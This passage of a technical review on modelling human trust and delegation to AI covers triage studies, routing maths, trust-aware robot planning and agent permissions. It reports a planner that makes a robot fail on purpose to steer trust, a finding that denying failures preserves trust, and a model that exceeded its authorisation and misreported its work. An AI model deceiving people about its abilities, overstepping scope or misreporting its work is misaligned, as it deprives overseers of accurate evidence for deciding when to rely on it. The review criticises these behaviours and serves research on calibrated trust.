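Cohn and colleagues used about 12 probes per attribute in their trial with 32 practitioners and judged that too few, yet they cut the number of scenarios to six in the next study. To compensate, they first turned each person's answers into a smooth distribution and later calibrated them against a reference group. Smoothing fills the gaps between answers but adds no information about the medic. The reference group, whose members answered both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios, does add information, but researchers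 must assume that an answer means the same for a new medic as it did for the group. That assumption might not hold if the reference group were civilians.

### How many people a study needs

In the military trial by McVay and colleagues, the analysis of several attributes had 64 people with four judgements each, or 256 in total. These are not 256 independent pieces of evidence, because a trusting medic tends to rate every system highly. If each person gives *m* judgements and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *N* judgements are worth about

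*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. McVay and colleagues do not report ρ. With an assumed value of 0.3, the 256 judgements carry the information of 256 / 1.9 ≈ 135 independent ones.

| Design, with ρ = 0.3 | Judgements | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 64 people, 4 each | 256 | 135 |
| 64 people, 8 each | 512 | 165 |
| 128 people, 4 each | 512 | 269 |

Recruiting more people therefore helps far more than asking the same people more questions. Even unlimited judgements from 64 people would provide only as much information as 64 / 0.3 ≈ 213 independent judgements.

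This formula applies to questions such as how much medics trust a system on average. But when each medic rates both an aligned and a misaligned system, her general readiness to trust affects both ratings and cancels out of the difference. If ρ is 0.3, this comparison needs about 30% fewer ratings than one where different people rate each system. McVay and colleagues showed each participant both kinds of system, so 135 is probably too pessimistic for their main question.

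Researchers also need enough scenarios, because if all 64 medics judge the same four, one confusing scenario can distort the result. They also need enough examples of the rarer choice. Participants in *Following Delegation Traces* chose full delegation in only 48 of 392 responses, which leaves little data for fitting a model with many variables.

### Splitting the records

Researchers fit a model to some of the records and test it on the rest. The right way to split the records depends on how the model will be used. A random split makes the model look better than it is, because ratings from the same medic end up in both sets and the model can do well on the test by learning her habits.

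- To predict the behaviour of medics the model has never seen, researchers should keep all of each person's records on one side.
- To predict choices in new situations, they should split by scenario and keep variants of the same dilemma together.
- To show that a model works in another field, they need to fit it in one domain and test it in another.

Testing a model on new people and new scenarios at the same time requires a lot of data. Suppose 60 medics each judge 20 scenarios, giving 1,200 records. If researchers hold out 12 medics and four scenarios, they can fit the model to 48 × 16 = 768 records and test it on 12 × 4 = 48. They must set aside the other 384, because each involves a medic or a scenario used to fit the model. A team should plan for this before collecting data. *OmniMechanism Design* could use only two of the tasks in Vodrahalli's dataset, judging art and detecting sarcasm,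 because the others had too few records left for testing.

New trials may make more demanding splits possible. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, tested AI for triage with DARPA and military medics in October 2025. If the questions were comparable, researchers could fit a model to American medics' answers and test it on British medics' answers. A split by domain is harder. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes In the Moment's move into cybersecurity, where people must balance confidentiality, integrity and availability. A medic's preference for treating her own unit has no obvious counterpart in cybersecurity, so researchers must first find out which attributes exist in both domains.

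### Consent and privacy

*Following Delegation Traces* obtained ethical and data-protection clearance before recruiting anyone, and its participants gave informed consent and could withdraw. Soldiers need further protection because an invitation from a superior can sound like an order. US Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 bars superiors from influencing whether their subordinates take part in research and from attending recruitment sessions for their own units. Medics who have treated real casualties may also find the scenarios distressing, so they should be able to stop without having to explain why to their unit.

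Some experiments depend on withholding information. In *Following Delegation Traces*, some participants rated the benchmark's correct answers, believing they came from an AI. Researchers can't reveal the true source beforehand without spoiling the test, so they should explain it afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

An attribute profile is more sensitive than an ordinary trust score because it may suggest that a medic protects herself before her patients or gives less care to people she blames. Cohn and colleagues warn that a system that copies a strong preference for quality of life could put patients with severe disabilities last. A commander might use a medic's profile to decide on a promotion, and a lawyer might cite it after a patient's death, even though it comes from a few imaginary cases. Researchers should state in the consent form who can see the profile, how long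 they will keep it and whether anyone may use it for decisions about the participant.

Removing names is not enough to make participants anonymous. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from two named military organisations, and only three of them were paramedics. If a public file gave each person's role and organisation, coworkers could probably work out which profile belonged to whom. Researchers can merge small groups, publish averages or give access only to approved teams. Audio recordings like those in the ASIST data are harder to anonymise because listeners may recognise a voice.

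### Simulated participants

Language models could answer thousands of probes without consent forms or fatigue, and researchers already use them to prepare studies. De Duro and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 simulate answers to their draft questionnaire before surveying people. This use doesn't establish whether simulated answers can replace human data.

An opinion-survey test by Ravichandran and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a language model told to act as a medic will choose as medics do. They prompted four models to answer as people from particular regions, education levels or income groups. On average, the models matched the group's answer 48.7% to 58.8% of the time. The prompts raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, but for people earning at least $100,000, the prompt lowered the largest model's accuracy from 70.0% to 56.4%. Newer models may do better, and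 predicting opinions is not the same as predicting delegation.

Simulated medics also have nothing at stake when they delegate, and they may be too alike. Ravichandran and colleagues set their language models to give the same answer every time, which makes a test repeatable but removes the variation a trust model has to explain. Allowing random variation would make the answers differ, but not necessarily in the ways real people differ.

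A simulator fitted to records of human behaviour has a better foundation. *OmniMechanism Design* built one from Vodrahalli's data to test ways of presenting AI advice. But such a simulator can reproduce only the kind of behaviour in its data, and nobody in that dataset could delegate before seeing the advice.

Researchers could test simulated participants by giving the same delegation task to 50 medics and 50 simulated ones. They should compare the delegation rates, the variation between individuals and the strength of the link between trust and delegation, since a simulation could match the average rate and still get the other two wrong. Until simulated medics pass such a test for the decision being studied, the safest way to use them is to find confusing probes and check the software before real medics take part.

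## Deciding what to hand over, and when

A trust model fitted to a unit's records can estimate how likely a medic is to delegate to an AI system. To decide whether she should, the unit also needs to know how well she and the system perform and how much harm their errors do. A delegation rule combines the model's forecast with this information.

### The delegation rule

The expected loss of a decision is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all the bad outcomes. Handing a decision to the machine is worthwhile when

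*L*ₘ + *C* < *L*ₚ.

Here *L*ₘ is the expected loss that remains when the machine decides and someone checks its work, *C* is the loss that checking itself adds, and *L*ₚ is the expected loss when the person decides alone. All three must use the same unit, such as minutes of delay or an agreed scale of harm.

In this invented example, each wrong ranking causes 10 units of harm, and the medic can either check the system's work briefly or re-examine every casualty.

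| Arrangement | Wrong rankings | Loss from errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic ranks alone | 20% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| System ranks, no check | 16% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| System ranks, brief check | 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| System ranks, full re-examination | 7% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Delegating with a brief check is best. Full re-examination leaves the fewest errors, but it takes so much of the medic's time that she would do better to rank the casualties herself.

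The same rule gives a threshold for individual cases. If *c* is the probability that the system's ranking is right after the check and *K* is the harm of an error, delegation is worthwhile when (1 − *c*)*K* + *C* < *L*ₚ, or

*c* > 1 − (*L*ₚ − *C*)/*K*.

With the brief check, the threshold is 1 − (2.0 − 0.5)/10 = 85%. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* points out that a system's stated confidence needs to be accurate only near such a threshold. Reporting 99% instead of 95% doesn't change the decision, but reporting 88% instead of 80% causes a wrong handover.

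When experts disagree about what counts as a good outcome, the unit must also choose whose priorities determine *K*.

Handing over a task also takes effort, because it has to be negotiated, specified and verified. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this effort "delegation overhead" in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for delegation among AI agents and people. The overhead can exceed the value of a short, predictable, low-stakes task, so they recommend doing such tasks directly.

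The best choice can change during a task, for instance when smoke begins to interfere with the system's sensors. But switching takes time. If the medic would save 0.5 units per ranking by taking over but needs 2 units of time to get an overview, she should take over only if more than four rankings remain. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without such a margin, a task can pass back and forth between two similar candidates, and they suggest waiting periods to prevent this.

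### Where the trust estimate enters

Trust affects how a medic uses the system. Suppose a trust model predicts a 70% chance that one medic will check the ranking briefly and a 30% chance that she will re-examine everyone. The expected total is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.1 = 1.68 units, so giving her the system is still better than letting her work alone. For a colleague who is 90% likely to re-examine everyone, the total is 2.04, and the unit would do slightly better to leave the system off until she has more training with it.

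Neither forecast changes how often the system is wrong. If a persuasive demonstration raises a medic's trust from 4 to 6 out of 7, the system's unchecked error rate is still 16%. The unit has to measure that rate by testing the system on comparable cases.

### A worked example of routing

Routing means deciding, case by case, whether the person or the machine should handle it. Suppose a person is right in 80% of all cases, whatever their type. The machine is right in 90% of routine cases, which make up 80% of the load, and in 60% of unusual ones. If the machine handles everything, its accuracy is

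0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

Perfect routing gives the machine every routine case and the person every unusual one:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%.

Now suppose the router sends a case to the better party with probability *q*, regardless of its type. Routine cases then come out right with probability 0.9*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.8 + 0.1*q*, and unusual ones with probability 0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.2*q*. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives an overall accuracy of

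76% + 12*q* percentage points.

This equals 84% when *q* is 2/3. A router that is right less often does worse than delegating everything, even though the machine does have weaknesses. Below *q* = 1/3, it does worse than never delegating.

In practice, people rarely keep routine cases and delegate unusual ones at the same rate. If a person delegates a share *r* of the routine cases and keeps a share *u* of the unusual ones, accuracy is (76 + 8*r* + 4*u*)%. Selective delegation beats full delegation only if *u* > 2(1 − *r*). Someone who keeps 10% of the routine cases must therefore recognise more than 20% of the unusual ones to do better than full delegation, and someone who keeps 30% must recognise more than 60%.

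The best policy also depends on how much harm errors do. In the last column of the table, an error in a routine case does one unit of harm and an error in an unusual case does three.

| Policy | Correct decisions per 100 | Harm per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 80 | 28 |
| Machine decides everything | 84 | 32 |
| Routing with *q* = 0.5 | 82 | 30 |
| Routing with *q* = 0.8 | 85.6 | 24 |
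| Perfect routing | 88 | 20 |

The machine makes fewer errors than the person but does more harm, because more of its errors fall on unusual cases. Routing now has to beat the person working alone, which requires *q* above 0.6.

Knowing how often someone will delegate does little to predict which of these results the team will get. Suppose a trust model correctly predicts that a medic will delegate 75 cases out of 100. The team gets 87.5 right if all 75 are routine, 83 if she picks them at random, and 81.5 if they include all 20 unusual cases. A useful model therefore has to predict her choice separately for each type of case.

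### Whether people or machines should do the routing

A person who routes cases must judge both her own chance of being right and the machine's. Psychologists call knowledge of one's own knowledge metacognition. A medic with poor metacognition may keep the head injuries she is worst at and hand the machine the fractures she handles well. Making these judgements can be difficult even with experience. The quiz teams described earlier muted their AI agents at the best moment in only 9% of decisions.

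Alternatively, the machine can decide which cases to pass to the person. Tomašev and colleagues call this arrangement promising, citing Hemmer and colleagues (2023). They add, citing Fügener and colleagues (2022), that it makes successful collaboration easier when the AI outperforms people. They attribute this to differences between people and AI systems in biases and metacognition. In the routing example, the machine would be the better router if it could recognise unusual cases more reliably than the person.

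But a machine's estimate of its own accuracy can be wrong too. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If the machine in the example reported 85% confidence on unusual cases instead of 60%, it would never pass one on, and accuracy would stay at 84%.

They also warn about the effects on workers. In ride-hailing and logistics, software already assigns tasks to people and measures their performance, and a growing body of research links these systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. A routing rule based only on the number of correct decisions would not account for these effects.

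### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method for training a system to choose between answering a case and passing it to someone else. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, it takes the other party's accuracy into account. Suppose a triage system has a 60% chance of judging a burn correctly and the medic has a 55% chance. A rule that hands over every case below 80% confidence would give this one to the medic. A system that has learned to defer would keep it, because the medic is more likely to be wrong.

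Fuchs (2022), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, used an intermediary to decide whether the human or the AI should have control. It predicts the behaviour of both with models inspired by human cognition, and selects whichever is likely to perform better. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, trained a manager program on observations of a team's performance. The manager could learn to delegate even when team members represented their surroundings differently, and it significantly outperformed the management methods it was compared with.

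Training such a router requires examples of how the person and the machine handle similar cases, and a way to score the results. The router also relies on the person still performing as she did in those examples. Once the machine takes all the routine cases, she sees only unusual ones, which may tire her or leave her out of practice. If her accuracy on them fell from 80% to 60%, even perfect routing would give only 84% accuracy overall, the same as delegating every case to the machine.

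Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Prescribing Partnership*, tested a related rule in clinical coding, which means assigning standard codes to the diagnoses and treatments in medical records. Their delegation boundary depends on how critical a task is and on the AI's epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the boundary by trial and error.

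The system used a customised language model and had an F1 score of 0.82 (maximum 1), compared with 0.74 for the alternative. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the coder finds. Effort fell by 45% and cognitive burden by 37%. The best delegation threshold was 0.75 in the formal model and about 0.72 after the trial-and-error adjustment. These thresholds should not be reused in other work, because the right one depends on how serious an error would be and how well the people involved would do alone.

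### Warning people whose trust is out of line

The simplest use of a trust forecast is to step in when someone is likely to rely on a system too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

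When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the doctor's trust rating from the previous case helped predict whether they would accept the AI's diagnosis. Doctors with high trust switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected a correct AI diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. A general warning against trusting the AI might therefore lead doctors to accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more correct ones.

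Srinivasan and Thomason instead matched the intervention to how much the person trusted the AI. When trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause also reduced over-reliance, but it did not help those who trusted the AI too little.

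These participants were adopting or rejecting advice they had already seen. A warning about delegation would have to come earlier and describe the type of case, for example by telling a medic that the system often misjudges head injuries. Whether to give a warning should also depend on the system's accuracy. High trust in a system that is right 99% of the time may need no correction, and a medic who hears a warning every time she trusts a good system will probably learn to ignore them.

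The researchers also tried to infer trust from the record of each interaction instead of asking for it. None of their methods could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. For now, a system that adapts to its users' trust has to keep asking them about it, which takes time that a medic with twenty casualties may not have.

### Planning around expected trust

A machine can also choose its actions according to how people are likely to react. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) is an early example of this trust-aware planning. In it, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object herself.

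The planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing a sequence of actions when an important part of the situation, here the person's trust, is hidden. The planner keeps a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7, updates these probabilities after every move and searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
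|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the planner's model of human behaviour, a person who believes that the robot will succeed with probability *b* leaves it alone with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* = *b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure.

For the glass, *x* = 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*) = 12*b* − 9. Someone with *b* = 0.6 would let the robot move the glass 14% of the time, while someone with *b* = 0.9 would let it 86% of the time. The same two people would let the robot move a bottle 65% and 71% of the time. The robot can therefore move the bottles while trust is low and use those successes to raise trust before it reaches for the glass.

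The researchers fitted their model to data from 222 online participants. It matched people's choices only slightly better than a model without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), despite having more parameters. Even so, the plan based on it worked well. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

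However, the robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake. The comparison also doesn't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A fixed instruction to start with the unbreakable objects might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

In another simulation, the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should step in. In one version, the planner could make the robot fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to test how the person would react. If she left it alone, the planner estimated that her trust was high and had the robot deliberately fail with the bottles, so that she would take over the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan had an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

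The result shows that maximising trust can reduce performance. But the method is deceptive because it gives the person false evidence about how well the robot handles bottles. The researchers chose it partly because their robot could not speak. A system with a screen could instead tell the person that it usually drops glasses, and the person would keep an accurate view of its other abilities.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) plans a robot's movements while allowing for the chance that its supervisor will take over because of low trust. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes an earlier study of people who ignore a robot's advice when their trust is low and people who do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot that plans around such reactions may manipulate the person in ways that harm their long-term relationship.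 The earlier study used reinforcement learning to train a robot policy that overcomes this problem.

A planner rewarded for increasing trust could also learn to hide failures. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people were more likely to let a robot work autonomously when they trusted it. Long explanations worked best for repairing low trust, but denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. The researchers plan to use their model to design a policy for managing trust. If that policy aimed only to keep trust high, it might recommend denying failures, which would hide evidence people need to decide when to delegate.

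*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) instead proposes keeping trust sufficient for the current task. If trust is too low, a team can give the robot less autonomy so that less trust is needed. For example, a medic who doesn't trust a robot to search a damaged building alone could steer it herself.

Under their framework, teams agree before a mission on when the level of autonomy should change. A robot might search a building on its own but refer the decision to a human if it has to choose between watching a target and helping a civilian escape. Webb and Hunt consider such value judgements a human responsibility and question whether robots in high-risk settings can align themselves with human values. They are more cautious than DARPA's researchers, who try to encode a person's priorities in the system. The framework is a proposal that its developers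 have yet to test as a whole.

### Letting the machine allocate tasks

In the methods above, the machine estimates how much a person trusts it. With artificial trust, it estimates how far it can depend on her and uses the result to assign tasks or offer help. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, divide this estimate into whether the person can do a task and whether she will do it. A simple version multiplies the two:

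*P*(task done well) = *P*(she does it) × *P*(she succeeds if she does it).

Suppose a system must choose a medic to restock supplies during a quiet period. One medic is 60% likely to do the task and, if she does it, 95% likely to do it correctly, so her overall chance of success is 57%. Her less experienced colleague is 90% likely to do the task and, if he does it, 80% likely to do it correctly. His overall chance is 72%, so the system should ask him.

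A machine cannot easily observe whether a person is willing to do a task. In one experiment, 54 people and simple artificial agents collected products in a simulated supermarket. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity were related to how trustworthy a participant was, but trustworthiness depended mainly on the person's strategy and what they thought they stood to gain or lose. A machine that treats a refusal as a lack of ability may therefore be wrong, because the person may have had something more useful to do.

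Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, suggests asking people directly about their competence and willingness. In one of her studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences only when the situation wasn't critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency. A medic might therefore welcome a say in who restocks the supplies but expect the system to ignore her preferences while casualties are arriving.

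The machine's assignments can in turn change how much people trust it. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a study of how people respond when a machine takes their willingness into account and tells them so. Assignments can also be unfair. If a system stops giving a medic difficult cases after two early mistakes, she can't show that she has improved. She should be able to see its estimate of her and challenge it, and the system should occasionally give her a difficult case under supervision.

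Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, studied allocation in larger teams. They simulated search-and-rescue missions with ten points of interest and compared four trust models with a baseline that ignored trust. The trust models included versions of *OPTIMo* and the Beta model, and a new model in which trust depends on whether a robot does better or worse than expected. They ran each combination of model and team 100 times.

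| Team | Terrain | Success rate without trust | Range with the four trust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 humans, 2 robots | Flat | 0.35 | 0.33–0.35 |
| 5 humans, 5 robots | Rough | 0.60 | 0.60–0.63 |

With ten humans and ten robots among dense obstacles, the new model and the Beta model tied for the highest success rate, at 0.82. Obi and colleagues conclude that trust helps most in large teams. But team size and terrain changed together, so the simulation can't separate their effects. The new model was also the fastest in the largest team, but by only 0.15 seconds, while completion times typically varied by about nine seconds.

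No people took part, so the results don't show how a human team would react to such assignments. "Trust" in the simulation was an estimate of a robot's ability based on its past performance. That makes it a sensible basis for assigning tasks, but a real person's trust may depend on many other things.

### Additional conditions for software agents

Software agents can edit files, send messages and spend money, often faster than a person can follow, so passing the delegation rule should not be enough to justify handing them a task. Suppose an agent saves one unit of work on each of 1,000 tasks but deletes another department's database during one of them, causing a loss of 500 units. The average gain is still 0.5 units per task, so delegation still passes the rule, even though the other department never agreed to the risk.

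An organisation can avoid this by setting three conditions that an agent has to meet regardless of its expected performance:

- **Permission:** someone with the authority to do so has allowed this kind of action.
- **Scope:** the action is part of the assigned task and uses only the agreed tools and data.
- **Reversibility:** someone can undo the action at an acceptable cost, or a person approves it beforehand.

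An action can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An agent assigned to remove duplicate patient records may have permission to delete files, but deleting an unrelated folder would be outside its scope. Merging the records of two patients with the same name would be within its scope but could be impossible to undo.

An agent can become more capable without becoming better at staying within its limits. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". An earlier Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the model went ahead with tasks without asking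 permission and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. A score for completed tasks would reward persistence even when the agent exceeded its authority, so developers need to count violations separately.

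The model also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. If an agent reports a failed task as a success, a trust model that relies on the agent's reports will count a success and predict too much trust. A user who believes the report will also trust the agent too much, so the prediction will look accurate. Evidence of what an agent has done should therefore come from independent logs or checks.

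Tomašev and colleagues propose matching permissions to the task. An agent could have standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse, but in fields such as health care it would receive access only for the current task, with human approval where appropriate. If it passes part of the work to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. An agent would automatically lose access if its reputation dropped suddenly or it showed signs of suspicious behaviour.

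They distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from trust, which they treat as a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy work. The machine in the routing example would have a record of 90% if it took only routine cases, even though it is only 60% accurate in unusual ones.

Their framework also requires that an agent receive a task only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or complex to verify, they recommend dividing it into parts small enough to check. This works better for code, which a developer can test automatically, than for triage, where the parts may be easy to check but experts still disagree about the final order.

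Verification becomes more important when agents delegate to other agents. If three agents each complete their part correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors and no checking, the whole task succeeds only about 86% of the time. The person who delegated the task may know only the first agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the next and send a signed report up the chain, with an outside body certifying that the agents' monitoring is reliable.

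## Testing a trust model and recognising its failures

A delegation rule can fail because its trust forecast is wrong. A unit should therefore test the trust model on held-out records, first from new people, then from new scenarios, and then from a new field of work.

### New people, new scenarios and new domains

Guo and Yang tested their Beta model on each participant in turn after fitting it to all the others. They also gave the model some of that participant's own trust ratings, so the test is relevant to predicting the trust of a medic who has already trained with the system and rated it. Predicting trust is harder for a medic who is using the tablet for the first time.

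Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to predict trust without such ratings. Thirty-two participants rated how much they trusted a household robot and a simulated self-driving car to do particular tasks, before and after watching each machine succeed or fail at two tasks. The researchers first held out about a tenth of the participants at a time and then one task at a time. The table shows the average prediction errors on a trust scale from 0 to 1.

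| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New task, household | New task, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Uses earlier trust and the machine's performance | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Also uses similarity between tasks | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The second model does not distinguish between tasks, yet it achieves half to three quarters of the improvement over assuming constant trust. Without that comparison, all of the improvement would have looked like evidence that people carry trust between similar tasks.

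The held-out tasks also closely resembled tasks in the training data, as picking up an apple resembles picking up a lemon. Soh and colleagues fitted separate models for household tasks and driving, so they did not test whether a model works outside its own domain.

A model may even fail for the same person in a later session. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for survivors. They fitted models to the first full session and tested them on the second. Some models described individuals, one described everybody, and three described clusters of people. The clusters were people who lost trust faster than they gained it (about a third), people who did the reverse (8%), and those in between.

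The worst errors of the individual models were larger than those of the two smaller clusters. Williams and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of one session that don't recur in the next. However, 8% is only about four people, and the worst error among four people will often be smaller than the worst among 51. The study also leaves open how to assign a new medic to a cluster.

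Tests in a new domain are the hardest. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) predicted people's trust from their behaviour around a robot, but the most informative signs differed between participants, and the only task was pouring in a simulated chemical plant. To test a triage model in cyber defence, researchers would have to freeze it and use it to predict what analysts delegate. Only general parts, such as how far a failure lowers trust, could carry over. If the model predicted delegation less accurately than a constant rate did, the unit should use the constant rate until it had new data.

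### Testing the probabilities

A trust model's probabilities should match how often people delegate. When it predicts a 70% chance of delegation, people should delegate about 70% of the time. This is also called calibration, but it differs from calibrated trust. A well-calibrated model might correctly predict that 90% of medics will hand head injuries to a system that handles them badly.

The Brier score measures the quality of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In the military trial, participants chose the aligned AI in 85% of forced choices. Someone who always predicted that choice would be right 85% of the time, and with a forecast of 0.85 each time would have a Brier score of

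0.85 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.15 × (0 − 0.85)² = 0.1275.

A trust model has to beat 0.1275 on the same choices. Suppose a model can distinguish the half of the medics who choose the aligned AI 95% of the time from the half who choose it 75% of the time.

| Forecast for the first and second group | Predictions that are right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 85% | 0.150 |
| 85% and 85% | 85% | 0.1275 |
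| 95% and 75% | 85% | 0.1175 |
| 100% and 60% | 85% | 0.130 |

All four forecasts name the aligned AI as the more likely choice for everyone, so they have the same share of correct predictions. The third is informative because it separates two groups. The fourth separates the same groups but exaggerates the difference between them, and it scores worse than the constant rate. Researchers can detect this exaggeration by grouping the forecasts and comparing each group's average forecast with the share of people in it who chose the aligned AI.

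The right baseline for a trust model depends on the experiment. If the AI systems are equally competent and differ only in their priorities, a baseline that uses only accuracy can't distinguish between them, so a constant rate is harder to beat. In a quiz where accuracy varies from 30% to 80%, the accuracy baseline is the harder of the two to beat. A medic's own past delegation rate is another simple baseline, and a model that can't beat it captures little beyond her habits.

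A small advantage may be luck. With 64 participants, the difference between Brier scores of 0.1175 and 0.1275 could depend on a few people. Researchers can check by repeatedly resampling the participants, keeping each person's data together, and seeing how often the advantage disappears.

### Whether the team does better

Accurate forecasts from a trust model don't guarantee better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the average is a poor guide to current teams. Tests should still compare the team with the better of the two working alone, because a team that beats the unaided medic may do worse than the system on its own.

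*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an upper limit to go with this lower one. The limit is the performance of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the person's prediction, the model's prediction and everything else known at the time, then chooses between the two predictions. In the earlier routing example, the machine alone was right in 84% of cases and perfect routing gave 88%. A team that used a trust model and reached 85% would have achieved a quarter of the possible gain.

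Some teams may do better if a rule combines separate human and AI judgements, so that nobody has to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this method, called independent aggregation, improves team accuracy. Where it is practical, a unit may not need to know how much its medics trust the system. It helps less when a medic has no time to make her own judgement, which is a common reason to delegate.

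### Automation bias and persuasive presentation

How a system communicates can make people trust it more. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning end-of-life care, cites research in which tone and persona affected trust and willingness to delegate. It adds that emotional framing especially influences non-experts.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Presentation changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. Across the conditions, each rise of 10 percentage points in how often participants followed correct advice came with a fall of about 8.8 points in how often they overrode wrong advice.

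That exchange raises accuracy by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8 = 5.3 points with an AI that is right 75% of the time, but would lower it by 1.3 points with one that is right 40% of the time. A rise in reliance that is about equal on right and wrong answers is therefore a warning sign, even if the team's results improve.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. A medic may follow a bad ranking despite visible bleeding, or she may overlook a casualty because the system raised no alarm. Researchers who count only accepted suggestions will miss the second kind.

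Reported trust is a poor indicator of this bias. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people's trust fell modestly after the AI made errors and their reliance fell even less, so a model based on trust ratings would have predicted too large a change in behaviour. This was the only study that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and none of the six formally tested whether reliance matched the system's performance over time.

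The order of an AI's successes and failures also affects how much people rely on it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a correct suggestion first relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than people who saw a wrong one first. The Beta model gives the same final estimate for either order. Researchers can test for this weakness by showing two groups the same results in opposite orders.

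### Trust that an update makes obsolete

Chen and colleagues criticise trust research that measures trust at a single point in time and overlooks how it changes as a system learns and behaves differently. The Beta model has a related weakness because it adjusts slowly after an update.

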